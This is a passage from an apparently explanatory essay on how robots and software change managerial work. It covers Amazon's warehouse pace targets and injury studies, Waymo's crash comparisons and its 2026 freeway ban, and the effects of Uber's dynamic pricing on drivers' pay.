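Dixon and colleagues think robots reduce the need for managers by reducing variance in production. A robot can repeat a complicated weld for hours without tiring, and it doesn't cheat on quotas. Managers spend much of their time checking effort and quality, so they have less to check when production is steadier. In Garicano's formula, workers would pass up a smaller share of problems even if they had learned nothing new. Halving that share, as in the example above, would halve the number of managers needed for a workforce of the same size.

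This differs from the automation in the rival explanation above, where the machine took over only common problems and managers stayed as busy as ever. The effect of robots on management may depend on whether they only take over the routine work or also prevent the exceptions.

Several findings fit the explanation. Firms that invested more in robots gave more weight to improving quality in their business strategy, but no more weight to cutting labour costs. After reorganising work, they were more likely to say that they could measure performance better. They also relied more on incentive pay based on individual performance, which makes more sense when results depend less on luck.

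But none of these findings measures variance or monitoring, because Dixon had no data on defect rates or on how managers spent their hours. Better measurement of performance also points to a second mechanism, which *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* helps to separate from the first. A technology can reduce workers' need for supervision, as steadier production does, or it can let each manager supervise more people, as automatic reports do. Wu told Knowledge at Wharton that technology can easily produce reports on what the robots did and what materials they used, the kind of reporting that managers tend to do.

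The second mechanism is closer to automating management, because a program that compiles shift reports could later assign the shifts too. Dixon checked that the main results held after accounting for general investment in information technology, but the published comparisons don't show what decisions, if any, these firms left to software. Firms often adopt robots and software together, as Amazon did in its warehouses.

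The change in the workforce is another possible explanation. Firms with more robots employed fewer middle-skilled workers, such as machinists and technicians, and more low-skilled and high-skilled workers. Low-skilled work tends to be standardised, so one manager can supervise many people doing it. Highly skilled workers often know more about their jobs than their managers do, and some need advice more than supervision. A firm might therefore need fewer managers even if its production varied as much as before.

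The explanation fits less well with the finding that employees of firms with more robots had less advance notice of their working hours. Dixon takes this to mean that robots had taken over the predictable work and left people with the rest. That may be so, but unpredictable hours also mean that someone, or some program, has to keep changing the rota, which would add to managerial work.

The evidence on managers is also weaker than that on total employment. For total employment, the researchers could use falling robot prices and each industry's share of manual jobs in 1995 to get closer to cause and effect. For managers, they compared the same workplaces over time and matched adopters with similar firms, which left 1,746 of 17,449 yearly observations. Dixon reports no sign that adopters were already losing managers before the robots came. However, the published series on managers runs by calendar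 year from 2001, so readers can't see how manager numbers changed in the years before each firm's purchase.

The survey's categories also limit the findings. The analysis of decision rights puts work supervisors and senior managers in one group, so it would miss a decision that moved from one to the other. It covers only two decisions, and neither is about daily work. The measure of span includes people who report to a manager's subordinates, while Bloom and colleagues counted only direct reports, so the two studies' results on span aren't directly comparable. The study is also limited to robots of the early 2000s.

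### AI and the number of layers

Newer studies of software cover a much wider range of firms, and their results are broadly similar. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies* followed 3,017 US public companies from 2010 to 2019, some of which adopted shared tools for planning and tracking team projects, such as Jira and Smartsheet. In the years after adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by about 3 percent compared with firms that had not adopted them. Job advertisements for other staff also put 5 to 7 percent more emphasis on skills for working without close direction.

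The second result is needed because a smaller share of managers does not by itself mean that workers decide more. If software lets each manager supervise more people, a firm can employ fewer managers and still leave every decision to them. But job advertisements are indirect evidence, because they describe what a company wants from recruits, which may differ from what it lets them decide.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on AI. It uses millions of online résumés to estimate the number of layers of hierarchy in more than 3,100 US public companies. If people in a company often move from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks higher. If they often move both ways, the two jobs probably belong to the same layer. The average company had an estimated ten layers, and companies had fewer layers after they adopted AI than before.

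Ewens and Giroud see this as support for models like Garicano's, in which easier access to knowledge reduces the need for people who solve other people's problems. But a company could lose a layer because a camera system inspects the welds and leaves less to supervise, or because a program assigns the shifts. The count of layers would be the same in both cases. Their résumé data also ended in 2023, before companies made much use of AI agents.

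It isn't clear that removing layers improves performance. In the same study, companies with more layers earned higher profits relative to their assets and had steadier operations, but they had higher overheads and less revenue per employee. An earlier summary by Ewens and Giroud reported that companies with fewer layers coped better with the shock of COVID-19. These comparisons are between companies that differ in many other ways, so they can't establish how removing a layer would affect a particular company.

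Fortune (2026) wrote in June that the flattening of companies by AI was still far from mainstream, and that the biggest changes were at companies that already had advanced digital systems. Mark Vena, a technology analyst quoted in the article, thought that much of management had become "workflow babysitting", which AI agents do well. If he is right, AI is mostly taking over coordination, and managers still make the harder decisions.

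Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, works out what would follow. In this model, each worker takes up a certain amount of a manager's time, which corresponds to h × (1 − F(z)) in Garicano's formula. AI reduces the routine part of it. Another part, the floor, remains for consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply try out first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story:

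time per worker = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the time each worker took before AI, f is the floor, K is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ is how effectively AI saves time. The span is 1 divided by the result. Suppose that each worker starts by taking up 2 percent of a manager's time, and compare no floor with a floor of half a percent:

| AI's effect (γK) | Span with no floor | Span with a floor of 0.5 percent |
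|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 9 | 500 | 154 |
| 99 | 5,000 | 194 |

The floor limits the span to 200, however much AI the firm buys. A firm could remove the floor, and with it any limit on the span, by letting machines make the consequential decisions as well. In this model, automating coordination and automating those decisions therefore lead to very different companies. A firm might still keep the floor because it wants a person to be accountable for each such decision, even when a machine could make it.

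The cap depends on the number of those decisions growing with the workforce. Promotion decisions take a manager's time for each worker, but choosing a factory site takes about as long for 500 workers as for 50, and Farach shows that such a fixed burden cannot cap the span by itself. Farach also assumed the floor rather than measuring it. To measure it fairly, researchers would have to list the consequential decisions before looking at anyone's span of control. Otherwise, they could adjust the list to explain any span they found.

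## Amazon warehouses: robots that move shelves and software that sets the pace

Amazon automates both engineering tasks and managerial decisions in its warehouses. Regulators, researchers and the company itself have studied how this affects the people who work with both kinds of automation. Most of that evidence is about injuries.

### Two systems in one building

Amazon's warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, opened in 2016 and covers about 15 football fields. It had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Amazon's Flagship Fulfillment Center Where Machines Run the Show* (2021). Workers stow incoming goods on tall shelves in a fenced area that only robots enter. When a customer orders something, a squat robot carries the right shelf to a station at the edge of the area. There, a worker called a picker finds the product, puts it in a bin and sends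 it to the packers. Before Amazon bought the robots' maker, Kiva Systems, in 2012, pickers walked the aisles. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) found that the Kent building still used this kind of robot, a model called Hercules.

Carrying a shelf to a station is an engineering task, and the robots do it without a person directing each trip. The second system manages the workers, and its fullest description is in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon by the HELP Committee, the US Senate committee responsible for labour. Workers have to complete a certain number of tasks an hour (which they call their "rate"), finish each task within a set time and limit their time off task. In jobs with a numeric target, such as picking and packing, Amazon ranks workers by the number of items they handle and automatically sends a written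 warning to the slowest 5 percent. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal.

Issuing a warning is a managerial decision because it changes what a worker must do to keep their job. Software that issues warnings automatically is therefore automating a managerial decision. European law limits some automated decisions of this kind. Amazon told Bloomberg Businessweek that most processes in its warehouses allow for human oversight or intervention.

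The controller at the pumping station has nothing more to correct once the water reaches its setpoint, but a ranking always has a slowest 5 percent. By ranking alone, 50 of 1,000 pickers would get a warning however fast they had all worked. In October 2020 Amazon also required that a worker's average be less than half the expected rate before it gave a warning, which would spare many of them. The committee's staff didn't know whether that condition still applied.

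Workers may not understand how Amazon measures their pace. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, described a worker, Aleah, who knew that she had to keep up an acceptable rate to avoid coaching and possible discipline, but did not know how Amazon calculated it. Any warning would reach her through ADAPT, software that managers use to track productivity, quality, safety and behaviour.

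### Fewer broken bones, more strains

Business school researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, describes severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, often lead to lighter duties but no missed days.

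The two percentages apply to different starting numbers, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. If an ordinary warehouse had 50 injuries of each kind in a year, a robotic one would have 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries, and the total would rise from 100 to about 119. The total would fall only if severe injuries had outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one in the ordinary warehouse.

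Robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, which explains the fall in severe injuries. The rise in strains is harder to attribute because the warehouses with robots also had higher targets. The news organisation Reveal found that pickers' quotas rose from about 100 items an hour to 400 in automated warehouses, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon warehouses robots higher injury rates report reveal*. That cut the time for each item from about 36 seconds to 9. In online posts that the three researchers analysed, workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting than in older buildings, but some reported pick rates two to three times higher.

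The robots made the faster pace possible by removing the walking, but Amazon chose the quota separately. It could have asked for 250 items an hour and left pickers some of the saved time. A comparison between robotic and ordinary warehouses therefore measures the combined effect of the robots and the quotas. That is the right comparison for a regulator who wants to know whether Amazon's robotic warehouses are safer as Amazon runs them, but it can't establish how many strains, if any, the robots would cause at the old pace.

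Burtch and colleagues found signs that pace mattered. At peak times such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, sprains and strains rose relative to cuts, bruises and fractures, and they rose more in robotic warehouses than in ordinary ones. The robots were there all year, so they alone can't explain a seasonal rise. Factors that affect both kinds of warehouse equally, such as tired staff in December, can't explain the difference between them. But robotic warehouses may take on more of the extra orders or temporary recruits, in which case part of the rise would come from inexperience.

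Simpler comparisons contradict each other. Engadget reported Reveal's finding that serious injuries were 50 percent more common at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023) cited data published by Amazon for 2022, in which robotic sites had 15 percent lower rates of recordable injuries and 18 percent lower rates of injuries that led to time off. Neither comparison accounts for other differences between the buildings, such as their size or the goods they handle. Definitions may also matter. If Reveal counted light-duty cases as serious, a rise in strains would raise its figure, while the three researchers would have classed the same cases as non-severe.

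### The pause in speed warnings

In early March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring its workers' rates, and two weeks later it paused the automatic warnings. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the beginning of May. Injury rates dropped to 40 percent below their 2019 level. Amazon set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why.

During the pause, Amazon switched off part of the managerial system but left the engineering system, the robots, running. This makes the pause more useful than a comparison between buildings for separating the two kinds of automation.

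The Senate HELP Committee's staff reconstructed the project from internal documents. The Soteria team analysed more than 4 million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables, including the weight people lifted, customer demand and warnings. It concluded that the pause helped reduce injuries. In some warehouses a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. It also estimated that 15 more hours of flexible time off made a full-time worker 15 percent less likely to report an injury.

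These findings support the same conclusion, but the pandemic makes it hard to be sure of the cause. Orders, staffing, the distance between workers and the rules on time off all changed within weeks. People who could stay at home when they felt sore might have had fewer injuries even if the warnings had continued. Injuries could also lead to warnings. A picker whose shoulder has begun to hurt might slow down, get a warning, and report the injury the following week.

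The team asked to keep the warnings paused while it studied the question, and proposed more flexible time off. Amazon's leadership turned down both and asked for more detailed proposals that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity. The team then suggested warning the slowest 3 percent instead of 5. Amazon used the 3 percent threshold when it restarted the warnings in October 2020, but has since gone back to 5.

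The team had begun by looking for policies that would reduce injuries. Under the new instructions, by August 2020 it was also calculating how fast people could work without the likelihood of injury exceeding a limit. It found that pickers in robotic warehouses could pick 341 items an hour, up from 282, if Amazon also filled every post, increased unpaid time off by more than 600 percent and issued many more warnings. The last condition seems inconsistent with the finding that warnings were correlated with injuries. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

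In mathematical terms, this swaps the objective and the constraint. The same data can be used for either calculation, but it doesn't determine which one to do. Somebody had to choose whether safety was the goal or a limit to stay within, much as the town had to choose which losses to count in its repair formula.

In the project's next test, at one warehouse in Washington State from April to June 2021, the robots stayed the same but pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in another job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons, including most strains) fell by half in the initial results. The average picking rate first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300 before the trial ended.

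That result is striking because the change was inexpensive and because it suggests that the trade-off between injuries and productivity may be temporary. But the trial covered only one building for three months, so the 50 percent fall could mean just a handful fewer injuries. Amazon considered testing rotation at eight more sites in 2022 and has said publicly that it introduced some form of job rotation. The committee's staff could not establish whether that was connected to the trial.

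### A gap between shelves

At a robotic station, shelves often arrive back to back. The Soteria team's last known proposal, in 2022, was to insert a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf. How much this would slow the work depends on how many items the picker takes from each shelf. Suppose that someone picks 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and that the gap is also 12 seconds:

| Items taken from each shelf | Shelves an hour with the gap | Items an hour with the gap | Rest in each hour |
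|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 43 | 257 | 9 minutes |

In the software, the gap is an engineering parameter that controls when the robots set off. An engineer might adjust it to prevent queues of robots without considering the physical strain on the pickers. Yet it determines how fast the pickers work and how often they rest. They work under it as they would under a supervisor's order to slow down, so choosing it is a managerial decision. This is true even if the gap is zero and nobody deliberately chose that value.

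Amazon could slow a picker from 300 items an hour to 240 by lowering her target or by lengthening the gap between shelves, and the two would feel quite different to her. With a target, she can work fast for half an hour and then ease off. If she misses it, she gets a warning, which leaves a record she can dispute. With a gap, she can't control when the next shelf arrives. If Amazon shortened the gap to speed her up, nobody would receive a new quota, and the only sign might be that shelves arrived sooner. Rules against excessive quotas, like those in a bill that California's legislature passed in 2021, may therefore not cover part of what sets the pace.

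Who gets to discuss the number also matters. Thomas Kochan, an industrial relations specialist at MIT, has argued that companies should design technology and jobs together instead of building the machine first and fitting the work around it. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* draws on his argument to argue that warehouse workers should take part from the beginning. If they join after the robots are running, people may already see the gap as a technical fact.

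A related Amazon study, Project Elderwand, estimated that pickers in robotic warehouses should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to limit the risk of back injury, according to the Senate HELP Committee's staff. That is about 216 an hour, excluding two half-hour breaks. The average was 2,398 per shift, and at some sites the number could pass 3,000. Only the first row of the table above would meet the limit.

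Elderwand proposed to enforce the limit with software. Picking stations already showed a 30-second message every hour that suggested stretching or breathing exercises. Under the proposal, the screen would stop giving work to anyone going too fast until they had taken a break. An average picker would need about an hour and three quarters of extra rest per shift to stay within the limit. Like the warnings, this would have automated a managerial decision, but for the opposite purpose of slowing people down. Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the company ran a small preliminary trial and that the tool didn't work. An Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce an upper limit because of how it sampled people's work. Amazon then chose other ways to reduce the risk.

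### What Amazon's second team found

Amazon disputes that speed causes injuries, relying mainly on the work of a second internal team, Core AI, made up of economists, engineers and applied scientists. In April 2022 the head of workplace health and safety asked Core AI to check Soteria's work. After Soteria proposed the gap, leadership asked for an independent analysis of how rate relates to injuries.

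Core AI reported flaws in Soteria's methods. In data from May 2020 to March 2022, it found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. Faster workers were injured less often. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team attributed this to some workers having both less skill and more "frailty", meaning an intrinsic likelihood of injury. On this account, slowing the robots would reduce productivity and prevent few or no injuries.

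Austin Nichols, an economist on the team, testified in October 2023 that Soteria had failed to account for other factors that could explain its results. He also rejected its conclusion that pausing the warnings had reduced injuries. He was testifying in Amazon's appeal against four citations for unsafe work that Washington State had issued in 2021 and 2022. The agency that heard the appeal overturned the citations, and at the end of 2024 the state was planning to challenge that decision.

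However, Core AI knew how fast people worked but not how fast Amazon expected them to work, and it acknowledged in its report that workers with high targets might rush and get hurt more. It also couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of its slow workers may have been slow because they were already injured, a possibility it raised in the report too. Such workers would make slow work look dangerous in Core AI's figures. One worker in Pennsylvania, for example, told the committee's staff that he made 212 picks an hour before hurting his shoulder and 55 afterward.

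Both teams could be partly right, because they were answering different questions. Suppose an experienced picker who handles 250 items an hour has a 1 percent chance of injury in a month, and a newcomer who handles 100 has a 2 percent chance. Comparing the two would make speed look harmless or even protective. But if working 50 items an hour faster adds half a percentage point to each picker's risk, slowing the shelves would make both safer. The gap would have changed each picker's pace, so comparing fast pickers with slow ones gives only weak evidence against it.

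Two other pieces of evidence bear on the missing targets. In a survey reported by Fortune (2023), 41 percent of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job, and those who found the pace harder to maintain were more likely to have been injured. The survey did measure strain against the expected pace, but it relied on workers' own accounts, and an injury makes any pace harder to maintain. Amazon's business intelligence analysts, using data from 2017 to 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injury at robotic warehouses and weak or no correlation in several other parts of the business. Pace may matter most where robots have removed the natural pauses. This would be an *interaction effect*, in which two changes together produce a result that neither would produce alone. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because, among other things, it ignored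 workers' length of service.

Core AI recommended against the proposed trial of the gap, and Amazon dropped it. A trial that assigned the gap to some stations and not others would have helped both sides of the argument by showing whether the same people got hurt less with it. Amazon instead tested holding short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than every four, for workers with six months or less in the job, and concluded that the more frequent meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries. Core AI had examined only the gap, so its report didn't address Soteria's earlier proposals on warnings and time off.

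This account also needs some caution. The committee's majority staff, not the full committee, wrote the report under the chairman, Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of Amazon. Nearly 500 current and former workers told the staff about their experiences, but they chose to come forward. Amazon handed over 285 documents, almost half of them training material for first-aid staff, but none of the data behind either team's analysis. The staff could therefore quote the two teams' conflicting findings but couldn't check which analysis was sound.

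### Software that assigns the workers

Warehouse managers used to spend much of their day deciding who worked where. They relied on spreadsheets and instinct until about 2014, when Amazon brought its best spreadsheet users to Seattle and engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended assigning fractions of a worker to stations, such as half a person at one and half at another.

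In spring 2019 executives told the managers at Kent to follow AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes. Managers could still override the program, but they were mostly told to leave it alone, even when they thought it was wrong. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, told Bloomberg Businessweek that at first his team would have done better than the software. It overreacted to small changes in demand and sent people to new stations, only to send them back a couple of hours later. It improved with time, and Amazon moved troubleshooting from each warehouse to an office in Arizona.

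A newer system, which Business Insider reported on in June and July 2026 from internal documents and messages, has revived the argument. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises the first report, a program called Full Facility Load Balancing checks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The documents included projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and based on hypothetical models.

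According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed account of the July report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, managers ignored the software's recommendations, kept more people than it allowed and edited time records to hide working hours. Some asked engineers to switch the controls off. As in 2019, managers complained that the program overreacted to short lulls and took people away from urgent work. Packages circled the building when they should have gone through the first time. One manager asked whether the program understood that a tall, heavy worker named Henry was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who was 67 and under five feet tall.

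Better tuning could fix the overreaction, as it seems to have done with AutoFlow. The point about Henry and Henrietta is harder to deal with. To account for who can do what, a program would need data on each worker's strength or speed, and a system that steers the heaviest work to the fastest people might well injure them.

Amazon wants managers to override the program less. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes an Amazon planning document as saying, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon's spokesperson replied that the report's premise was wrong. The spokesperson said the company was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information as package volumes changed, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that Amazon would refine the system before any wider use. According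 to the spokesperson, the quotations came from an early planning document and a channel where a few managers gave feedback on the pilot, and didn't reflect the current state of the technology.

The reply and the documents don't necessarily conflict, since one describes a pilot and the other a plan. Enforcement would turn the program from decision support into managerial automation. In an early test, this took only a change of setting, as it would at the pumping station. A warehouse manager wrote to ask that enforcement be turned off at once, promising to explain later, and an Amazon product manager turned it off within minutes.

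Enforcement would also leave managers answerable for late packages when they no longer control the staffing. A manager who expects to be blamed for a shortage has good reason to keep a few extra people, which may explain some of the hidden hours better than a general dislike of algorithms would. Those extra people cost Amazon money, but perhaps give everyone on the shift a little slack.

Another internal document argued that without enforcement nobody could measure how accurate the algorithm was. The argument has some merit, because once a manager has overridden an assignment, no one can see how it would have turned out. But Amazon also listed fewer manual interventions among its measures of success for 2026, and it could meet that measure by removing the override, even if staffing didn't improve.

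Amazon's sort centres, where packages change trucks on the way to customers, plan their staffing with a system that keeps better records of when staff disagree with it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes software that calculates 31 planning figures, such as expected attendance, for more than 100 sites every week. Staff at a site can override a figure. The software approves small changes automatically and sends larger ones to a regional manager, so some of the authority to decide moves up a level, as the choice of technology did in the Canadian firms. It also records who made each change, when, and why. Amazon could use these records to compare the overridden forecasts with what happened and learn when its managers were more accurate. AWS reports that planners' time on this work has fallen by 70 percent, from more than ten hours a week to three or four, mostly spent reviewing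 overrides. AWS says it aims to fully automate the process, with minimal manual intervention.

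## Robotaxis and ride-hailing: automating the driver or the driver's manager

Amazon runs both kinds of automation in the same buildings, which makes their effects hard to separate. Taxi services allow a clearer comparison, because some companies have automated the driving while others have kept human drivers and automated much of their management. Waymo runs cars without human drivers. Uber relies mostly on human drivers, but its software selects which trips to offer them, sets the pay for each trip, and has suspended some drivers. Researchers call this *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign work and to monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

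### Four ways to run a taxi

| Service | Who drives | Who matches cars with passengers | Who takes a driver or car off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional taxi firm | A person | A dispatcher | The firm's manager or the licensing authority |
| Uber with human drivers | A person | Uber's software | Uber's software in some cases, its staff in others |
| Waymo's own service | Waymo's software | Waymo's software | Waymo's managers and regulators |
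| Waymo cars booked through Uber | Waymo's software | Uber's software | Waymo's managers and regulators |

The conventional taxi firm automates neither the driving nor the managerial work, and Uber with human drivers comes close to automating only the managerial work. None of the four arrangements automates only the driving, because Waymo also automates its own dispatch. When Uber began offering Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, Uber's software dispatched the cars and Waymo's drove them.

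People still make Waymo's larger decisions, such as where to operate, when to pause the service and when to recall the cars. In California they share those decisions with two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may run, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a new vehicle and an updated passenger safety plan, which it needed because the DMV had let it expand into more of the state (CPUC, 2026). Officials can also clear driverless cars from an area during an emergency. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, cars already inside must leave and no others may enter.

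Automating the driver also removes some managerial decisions. Waymo has no drivers to pay, rate or suspend, so it doesn't need to make those decisions, which Uber has automated. Waymo employs people who provide information when a car requests help with an unusual situation, but the car still does the driving.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, its cars had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag were both 82 percent less common than with human drivers, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 percent less common.

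The company builds the comparison in four steps:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, which cover every crash with an alleged injury, whoever was at fault.
2. It works out a human crash rate from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, police never hear about 32 percent of crashes with injuries.
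4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

The correction in the third step has a noticeable effect. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent. But the airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82 percent reduction, so the correction can't account for most of the result.

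The comparison also depends on how people drive in each city. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. In the two cities where Uber offers Waymo's cars, it is 84 percent (Austin) and 87 percent (Atlanta). Those figures fall within the range for the other cities, so there is no sign that the choice of dispatcher affects crashes much, although the cities differ in many other ways.

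Waymo's safety advantage also depends on the type of crash. At the human rate, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, since a car that never runs a red light can still be hit from behind.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers counted only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have had to report them to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million.

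Some of Waymo's safety advantage could come from things other than better driving, but little of it seems to come from its cars being new or sometimes having nobody inside to hurt. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and deployments show the same reduction as injuries. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90 percent fewer than recent models.

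Other gaps in the comparison are harder to fill. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. It doesn't report deaths separately because Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically reliable result. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

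Waymo doesn't compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, which is the most important gap in its figures for separating the two kinds of automation. The company points out that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers. The figures therefore can't show whether algorithmic management makes human drivers safer or more dangerous. Falling pay might lead them to work longer and drive tired, while fear of a bad rating might make them more careful.

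### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has had safety problems. It began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. In May 2026 it paused them because its cars had been driving into construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year.

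On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them, a procedure called a traffic break. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson who called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It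 also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority, while its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

A closed lane is a managerial decision in the sense used here, because a road agency or police officer has set a limit that everyone on the road has to work under. Driving therefore includes recognising other people's decisions, including those signalled by a row of cones or a patrol car weaving across the lanes. A car could control its speed and its distance from other vehicles perfectly and still fail to recognise these decisions.

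Waymo's managers also had a part in what happened. After pausing the service in May, they later decided that the cars were ready to go back. The DMV objected partly to that decision, because the same kind of incident had happened again after the company took corrective measures. Better cone detection would address the driving fault, but Waymo also needs a sound way to judge when a fix has worked.

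Using the same software in every car makes a fault more serious but also easier to stop. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which three human drivers would be less likely to do. But the DMV could take every driverless Waymo off the freeways by changing one permit, and no regulator could stop a particular bad habit among human drivers that way.

It isn't clear that the ban makes the roads safer overall. It protects construction workers from a known hazard, but passengers who would have taken a driverless car on the freeway may now ride with a human driver. If Waymo's freeway record resembles its record on ordinary streets, that could lead to more injuries. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison, so the regulator had to act on the incidents without one.

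### Pay that drivers can't work out

Uber's software calculated fares and pay in Britain long before drivers began to object to the algorithm. A passenger's fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

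Uber therefore replaced one automated calculation with another. People at Uber had chosen the old formula, and any driver could check the result. The software now has much more room to decide what each trip is worth, and the driver can't see what the passenger paid.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the effects with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps drivers obtain their data. European and British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 Uber drivers contributed theirs. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, adjusting for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel:

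| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14 percent |
| Pay per hour, counting only time on a trip or on the way to one | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3 percent |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60 percent of their working time before the change and 53 percent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, pay per hour would have fallen by about 66 pence instead of £3.14. Roughly four-fifths of the fall therefore came from longer waits, and the rest came from lower pay while drivers were busy.

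Longer waits could have causes other than pricing. Drivers in the study blamed a recruitment drive, and one estimated that 10,000 new drivers had joined. Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it little, and they let passengers get a car sooner. If recruitment was the main cause, drivers lost more from a decision about the size of the workforce than from the software that prices their trips. Binns and colleagues say their study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, since passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed.

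The evidence on Uber's share of the fare is more direct, because it comes from individual trips. The mean share stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive trips, on which drivers also earned less per minute.

A stable average can hide that pattern. If Uber keeps 15 percent of a £10 fare and 35 percent of a £40 fare, the two percentages average 25, but Uber has kept £15.50 of the £50 total, or 31 percent. In the study, the amount Uber kept per hour that a driver was on a trip rose from £8.47 to £11.70, although the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the worst of the pandemic.

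Among the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in hours or experience, though the 21 who earned more tended to accept more of the trips they were offered.

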